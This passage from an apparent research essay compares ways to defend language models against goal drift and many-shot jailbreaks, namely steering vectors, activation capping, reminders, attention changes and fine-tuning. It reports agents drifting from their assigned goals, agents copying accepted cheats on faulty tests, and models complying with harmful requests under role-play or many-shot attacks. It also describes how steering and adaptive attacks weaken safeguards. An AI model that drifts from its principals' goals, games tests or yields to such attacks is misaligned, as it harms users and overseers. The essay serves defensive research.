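*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that drift levelled off, although it should keep growing if evidence for the wrong goal keeps accumulating. The study tested two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen2-7B on two tasks. In one, the model rewrote a passage under fixed rules while new instructions increasingly conflicted with them. In the other, it played a customer in τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail conversations. The study measured drift as the KL divergence between the model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1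 given the same conversation.

Their recurrence model describes how this divergence D changes from one turn to the next:

D at the next turn = D + g(D) + noise − δ

Here g(D) is the systematic change and δ is the effect of a reminder. They fitted g as a straight line, a + b·D. If b is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, and D settles at −a/b, where a + b·D is zero.

Suppose a is 2, b is −0.5 and D starts at zero. Without noise or reminders, D goes to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and levels off at 4. If b were zero, nothing would pull D back, and it would go to 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The belief formula is closer to the second case. Its evidence grows more slowly over time, but old evidence never fades and there is no ceiling as long as α is below 1.

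Reminders also work differently in the two models. In the model where drift levels off, a single reminder that lowers D by 2 loses half its effect by the next turn, so reminders have to continue. A reminder at every turn that lowers D by 1 each time reduces the final level from 4 to 2. In the model where evidence accumulates, a single reminder has a lasting effect, but further evidence eventually outweighs it.

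The data only weakly support the idea that a force pulls drift back. The fitted slopes without reminders were −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B and −1.43 for Llama-3.1-8B. Independent random fluctuations around a fixed average would also produce a slope near −1, because a lower value tends to follow a high one. With reminders, the smaller model's slope was −2.44, and a recurrence with a slope below −2 swings more and more widely instead of settling.

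The measure could also miss drift because GPT-4.1 reads the same conversation. If both models drift in the same way, the divergence between them stays flat. The models also differ from the first turn, before any drift. The conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns, so they are weak evidence about an agent that works for hours. Still, an AI judge rated how well the simulated customers kept to their goals, and its ratings were stable or improved slightly over the conversation, which suggests that drift does not always build up.

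The takeover results fit neither model well. A model with a single resting level should return to the same behaviour wherever it starts, but Qwen3-235B kept to its goal from a clean start and kept drifting from a drifted one, at least for the length of the tests. Feedback could explain this, because each drifted action becomes another example to imitate. Suppose the log-odds of a drifted action are −4 + 8x, where x is the share of drifted actions in the record (the numbers are invented). The probability of a drifted action is then 2% with a clean record and 98% with a fully drifted one, so both states tend to persist. This agrees with Menon and colleagues' observation that models almost always followed one goal completely after the goal changed, and rarely mixed the two.

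### Reminders and attention to the system prompt

Reminders are the simplest intervention. In τ-bench, Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and the judge's ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. However, reminders lowered the fitted resting level for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for Llama-3.1-70B from 14.8 to 15.7.

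The timing of a warning matters when the record already contains an approved bad example. In Vaid's teams, after a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, the cheating rate was 20% when the cheat in the record had no label and 82% when it was marked as accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in view, one warning cut the number of cheaters from 61 out of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2.

Changing attention can keep the original instruction influential without repeating it. The method that Li and colleagues proposed for this, split-softmax, changes the share of attention on the system prompt, π, in every head:

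new π = π^k

The exponent k lies between 0 and 1. The method scales down the attention on all other tokens so that the weights still add up to one. With k = 0.5, a 16% share of attention on the system prompt becomes 40%, and a 1% share becomes 10%, so a 16-fold fall becomes a fourfold one. The method slows the fading but doesn't stop it, since π^k still approaches zero when π does. At k = 0, the system prompt would get all the attention, and the model could not attend to the conversation.

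Split-softmax is a learning intervention as defined here, because it weakens the influence of everything after the system prompt. Li and colleagues compared it with repeating the system prompt and with classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference the system prompt makes to the next word. Stronger settings of all three lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test, so the researchers compared the methods at settings that lowered it by roughly the same amount. Overall, split-softmax did as well as repetition or better. Repetition uses up context, but it did better late in the conversation, which is the part that matters most for long tasks. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round and poorly later.

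These results come from 20 pairings of five system prompts on Llama 2 70B. Split-softmax might help an agent whose instruction has faded, and it should help an agent notice that its system prompt has changed. It is less clear that the method would help when the context contains a record of drifted behavior, since Qwen3-235B already gave its system prompt priority over a direct order that contradicted it.

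### Steering the model's character

Behaviour steering needs a direction that suits the agent's goal, and goals vary between agents. Someone would have to build a low-emissions vector for that one task, and it would be wrong as soon as the fund changed its goal. A more general option is to steer the model's character with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits or roles.

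In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded activations while three open models played up to 275 roles and while the models answered as themselves. They call the direction given by the difference between the two average activations the Assistant Axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The further a model was from the assistant end, the more likely it was to answer harmful questions (r between 0.39 and 0.52).

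Adding a fixed vector towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks, with slightly more refusals in some models. Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping, which only sets a minimum:

new h = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis (taken to have length one) and τ is the minimum. If h·v is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. Otherwise, it changes nothing. A longer context therefore can't push h·v below τ. Unlike CLAS, this method combines no effect up to a threshold with a growing correction beyond it. The context can still affect the reply through other directions.

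Capping 8 of 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and 16 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores for instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some rose slightly. The most likely side effect seems to be that the models become less able to play a role or write in an unusual voice when a user wants that, and none of these tests measured it.

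This kind of drift may have little to do with goal drift. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, so the model was mostly responding to what the user had just written. An agent that buys the wrong stocks may still be a polite assistant, in which case the cap would never take effect. Pushing the agent towards helpfulness might backfire, because Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, for example by mentioning pension funds. There seems to be no published test of activation capping on a trading or coding agent that has drifted.

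### What an agent still has to learn

Reducing all learning from the context would make an agent worse at its job. A coding agent has to learn from an error message that a command failed, or it will keep repeating the command. Similarly, when Demircan and colleagues switched off the prediction-error feature in Llama 3 70B, the model played its game significantly worse.

It could also *cause* goal drift. In the goal-switching task, the agent learns from a tool that the fund has reached $5 billion. If it ignored that result, it would keep buying high-emission stocks and get a high drift score. The warnings in Vaid's experiments also worked through the context, so an agent that learned nothing from its teammates would miss the warnings as well as the cheats.

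It would be better to weaken the influence of the agent's past choices and leave tool results at full strength. The software that runs an agent usually tracks which text the model wrote and which came from a tool, so this is easier than finding an attacker's demonstrations inside a user's message. But past choices are also useful, because an error message means little without the command that caused it, and an agent's earlier reasoning can remind it of its goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though most of the individual differences were not significant.

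Starting again with a summary is a cruder way to be selective. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of Vaid's agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Passing on only the notes removed most of the bad influence, but the experiment measured only cheating, so it is unclear how much useful knowledge was also lost.

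## The case that changing the learning is sturdier, premise by premise

The argument for learning interventions has five premises:

1. Models learn these failures from their prompts.
2. A defender can change that learning without pushing the model towards a particular behaviour.
3. A longer context cannot make up for the change.
4. Useful learning survives.
5. The change also works on behaviours and inputs that its designers did not tune it on.

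If all five are true, a learning intervention should keep working in contexts long enough to outweigh a steering vector.

Models learn both failures from their prompts, but this learning doesn't fully explain them. Nonsense prose weakened one large model's refusals more than harmful demonstrations did, though filler caused much less goal drift than a real record of actions did.

Defenders can change the learning separately, at least in part. Removing role markers weakens an invented dialogue and doesn't affect a prompt without one. But nobody has found a reliable way to adjust the evidence rate in a standard transformer.

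The third premise fails for most of the methods because slowing the rate at which evidence accumulates only delays the crossover. The premise holds only if the total evidence is bounded or the slope is zero. The fine-tuning that came closest to meeting either condition was tested against attacks of at most 48 demonstrations.

### What ordinary tasks gain from examples

A defence that weakens all learning from the prompt also weakens what users teach the model with their own examples. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such examples can help. It tested a version of Llama 2 7B with an 80,000-token context window on five tasks that involved sorting short texts into categories, such as 77 kinds of banking query. Going from 10 examples in the prompt to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 percentage points on average, and by as much as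 50.8. On the task with the most categories, fine-tuning on the same number of examples never did better than putting them in the prompt.

Later models also benefit, though less uniformly. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found the same steady improvement on classification, but mixed results on maths problems when each demonstration included a worked solution. Models trained to reason before answering generally improved. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 worked examples to 73.1% with 128, and its reasoning became 24% shorter. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy with the same 128 examples was 65.8%. Models without such training, including Llama 3.3 70B, often got worse as examples were added.

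Recent closed models also learn from demonstrations. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra, without writing out any reasoning, passed 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations on a puzzle about moving around a network of fruit names.

Weakening the examples should do less harm on easy tasks. On one of the classification tasks, Bertsch and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B stopped improving fairly early as examples were added, and some of their gain came just from learning which labels were allowed. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with up to eight examples. Two of the models did best with no examples. Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 0.88 with none to 0.70 with eight, where 1 is perfect. Weakening the examples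 might even help in a case like this, but this is one small test on older models.

A defender might also keep much of the benefit with fewer, better examples. When Bertsch and colleagues chose the demonstrations that shared the most words with each query, the standard Llama 2, which has a window of about 4,000 tokens, scored 93.2% on the banking task. With random demonstrations, the same model scored 56.4% and the version with the 80,000-token window scored 88.1%. A strict limit on the number of demonstrations would bound the total evidence and, on this task, would lower the score very little.

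However, the benefit of selecting similar examples doesn't carry over to reasoning. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the examples most similar to the question gave worse results than an unselected set. Selecting by similarity is also risky if an attacker supplies the examples, because a harmful request would then retrieve the harmful demonstrations closest to it.

### Reducing all learning or only the harmful part

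A general reduction weakens every example, so it doesn't need a list of harms, but it loses some of these gains. A selective reduction weakens only the harmful examples, so something has to recognise them. It therefore has the same weaknesses as a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories.

Suppose a classifier removes 90% of harmful demonstrations and misses the rest at random. An attack that needed 36 demonstrations now needs about 360, so the classifier delays the crossover without preventing it. If the attacker finds a topic or wording that the classifier always misses, 36 demonstrations are enough again.

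Classifying the whole prompt is easier, since an attack with hundreds of harmful examples gives the classifier hundreds of chances to detect one. But refusing the request would then be simpler than adjusting what the model learns from it. Goal drift is harder to detect this way. Buying shares in an oil company, for example, is not harmful in itself and is a mistake only if the agent's goal rules it out, so the classifier would need information about every agent's current goal.

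Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, ran into this dilemma with models that accept both images and text. Their theory is another version of prior plus evidence, and it offers a defender three options: lower the prior for harmful behaviour, allow fewer demonstrations, or reduce the average evidence in each. They reject the first because it requires retraining, and the second because it damages useful learning. (A steering vector can lower the prior without retraining, so the first option deserves more attention than they give it.)

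For the third option, they add safe demonstrations to the prompt as counter-evidence. In simplified notation, their formula becomes

log-odds = prior + h·e − c·r

where h is the number of harmful demonstrations, e is the evidence in each, c is the number of safe demonstrations and r is the evidence in each of those. Adding eight safe demonstrations subtracts 8r, however many harmful ones there are. It lowers the average evidence per demonstration, but e stays the same. By the definitions used here, that is a shift of the prior, which an attacker can outweigh by raising h.

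Adding eight safe demonstrations also lowered the average score of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on ordinary benchmarks from 79.1 to 76.8, and that of a much smaller model in the same family from 59.2 to 56.1. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the defence selective. A separate detector scores each prompt for risk, and the system leaves low-risk prompts alone, adds safe demonstrations to uncertain ones and refuses high-risk ones. This protects ordinary use, but it leaves the model undefended against attacks that the detector scores as low-risk.

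A selective method might not need a separate detector if the model already treats harmful and harmless examples differently. Dai and Patel (2026) tested whether models do this in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* They mixed demonstrations of an assistant complying with harmful requests and with harmless ones. If models learned a general rule to comply, both kinds would have the same effect.

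They did not in any of the four models. Adding harmless examples to a fixed number of harmful ones made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B *less* likely to answer a harmful request. According to the fitted formula, adding 31 harmless examples roughly halves the odds that these two models comply. The harmless examples had no significant effect on OLMo-3.1-32B and very slightly increased compliance in GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model.

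Training seems to create some of this separation. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo from different stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples still made harmful compliance more likely, but after direct preference optimisation they no longer did. A selective reduction therefore seems feasible in principle, because the model has information that distinguishes the two kinds of example. This doesn't establish that a defender can use that information to weaken one kind and spare the other. The best evidence that one can is still Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning, which stopped most attacks and left the model able to learn a simple task from examples.

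For agents, selecting by source removes the need for a classifier to judge which past choices were harmful. Weakening the influence of all the agent's past choices also weakens the influence of the good ones, though.

### Harms that need their own vector

Steering requires choosing a behavior for the vector to target. Refusal covers many harms, and Ball and colleagues found that vectors made from one kind of jailbreak also worked against others. But a refusal vector isn't designed to stop a model from insulting its users, or an agent from buying the wrong stocks. A method that limits how far examples can move the model doesn't need a separate vector for each of these behaviors. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, fine-tuning also stopped nearly all attacks built from two sets of harmful requests that weren't in the training data.

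Steering vectors can also weaken a model's safety when they target other traits. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used Panickssery and colleagues' method to steer six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50.

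In all but the smallest model, the more a vector pointed along the model's refusal direction, the less often attacks succeeded (correlations between −0.92 and −0.95). One such vector also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. But removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction shrank the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore the part they removed.

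Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found similar side effects from vectors that a developer might add to make a model more useful. (This is not the group that built the Task Operator.) One vector made models less likely to refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered such refusals from 2% to 0%, but the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 2% to 38.5%.

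Another vector encouraged replies in JSON, a structured data format. It raised the share of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies that were valid JSON from 61% to 74%, and the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0% to 11.5%. An automated jailbreak succeeded 77% of the time on the unsteered Llama 2 model, 89% with the JSON vector, and 95% with the compliance vector. In a preliminary test, including harmful prompts in the data used to build the compliance vector reduced the damage.

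None of these vectors was meant as a defence, so the results don't show that a refusal vector is unsafe. They are more worrying for a defender who needs a separate vector for each harm, since one vector might cancel another's effect. Learning interventions might have similar side effects, but nobody seems to have checked them as thoroughly.

A vector computed from short prompts may also not suit long ones. Bigelow and colleagues computed vectors from prompts that already contained demonstrations, and found that adding a single demonstration abruptly changed the vector's direction. When rescaled to the same length, the vectors from longer prompts also had a weaker effect than the one computed without demonstrations, and they could not explain why. This may not matter in practice, because the vector computed without demonstrations still worked as their formula predicts with up to 128 demonstrations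 in the prompt.

### Requests with no examples to learn from

The best argument for behaviour steering is that it also works on prompts without demonstrations, where a learning intervention has no effect. Many jailbreaks use role-play or persuasion instead of examples, so a defence aimed at learning from examples may do little against them. A refusal vector still pushes the model towards refusing them.

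The evidence for learning interventions also comes mostly from small open models. Ackerman and Panickssery tested one model with 8 billion parameters, and most of the work on attention used models of similar size or smaller. Larger models may need stronger interventions, since Llama-3.1-70B adopted Bigelow and colleagues' personas after only a few demonstrations. Other models may need little intervention. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance stayed low in Dai and Patel's tests even with 128 demonstrations, perhaps because OpenAI had already trained it against such attacks.

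Neither kind of method has been tested enough against attackers who adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attacks tailored to each defence broke 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. No one seems to have run such a test on SafeEnd or on the learning interventions described here, so the low attack success rates reported for both kinds of method are probably too optimistic.

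### Who can use each method

Steering vectors, changes to attention and changes to write strength all require access to the model's internals. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone can get it for an open model. A company that builds a product on a closed model usually can't use these methods, because it can only send and receive text.

Fine-tuning requires the ability to train the model, but it puts the protection in the weights, so the protection remains when a developer releases them. People who run an open model can leave out a text filter or a steering vector. They can also undo safety training by training the model further, as Ackerman and Panickssery point out, but that takes more effort.

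Changes to the input are available to many more people. A company that hosts a model can strip role markers from user messages. Anyone who writes the software around a model can limit the number of examples, repeat the agent's goal, or hand over to a fresh agent with a summary. They can also add SafeEnd's refusal after each request, which Chen and colleagues found adds little running time or prompt length. A company without access to the model's internals can therefore use both kinds of method, since the added refusal is behaviour steering and the limit on examples is a learning intervention.

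### Using both kinds together

The belief formula predicts that the two kinds of method should reinforce each other even without a cap on the evidence. Steering changes how much evidence is needed to reach the crossover point, and a learning intervention changes how much evidence each demonstration adds, so their effects on the crossover point multiply. In the earlier invented example, where γ is 1 and α is 0.5, a shift of −6 and a halved evidence rate each raise the crossover for a harmful behaviour from 36 demonstrations to 144, and together they raise it to 576.

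Either method could reach 576 alone, but at a higher price. The next table gives the number of demonstrations needed for a crossover, assuming that the steering vector doesn't affect the harmless task:

| Defence | Harmful behaviour (b = −6) | Harmless task (b = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 4 |
| Shift of −18 | 576 | 4 |
| A quarter of the evidence rate | 576 | 64 |
| Shift of −6 and half the evidence rate | 576 | 16 |

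Steering as strong as the −18 shift may stop working or damage ordinary text, even though that shift looks ideal in the table. Cutting the evidence rate to a quarter avoids this problem, but the harmless task then needs 16 times as many examples. Combining the two requires only a third of the shift and four times as many examples for the harmless task. The combination also gives some protection against harmful requests that come without demonstrations, which a learning intervention alone does not.

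This prediction assumes that the two changes don't interfere with each other, but they might, because both act on the same activations. A change to attention alters what the steering vector is added to, and the vector may alter which tokens later layers attend to. Bigelow and colleagues found that demonstrations and steering both had relatively little effect on narcissism, so a behaviour that the model learns slowly may also be hard to steer.

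Ackerman and Panickssery came closest to testing a combination. They added vectors during fine-tuning, but this did not reliably beat fine-tuning alone. They suspected that the model had not learned what the vectors meant, so they first trained it on tasks that it could solve only by learning this. In one task, the model was given random tokens, half marked with a "user" vector and half with an "assistant" vector, and had to repeat the assistant's tokens. It learned to do this perfectly, but the skill did not transfer at all to refusing many-shot attacks. None of these vectors steered the model towards refusal, so the combination in the table still appears to be untested.
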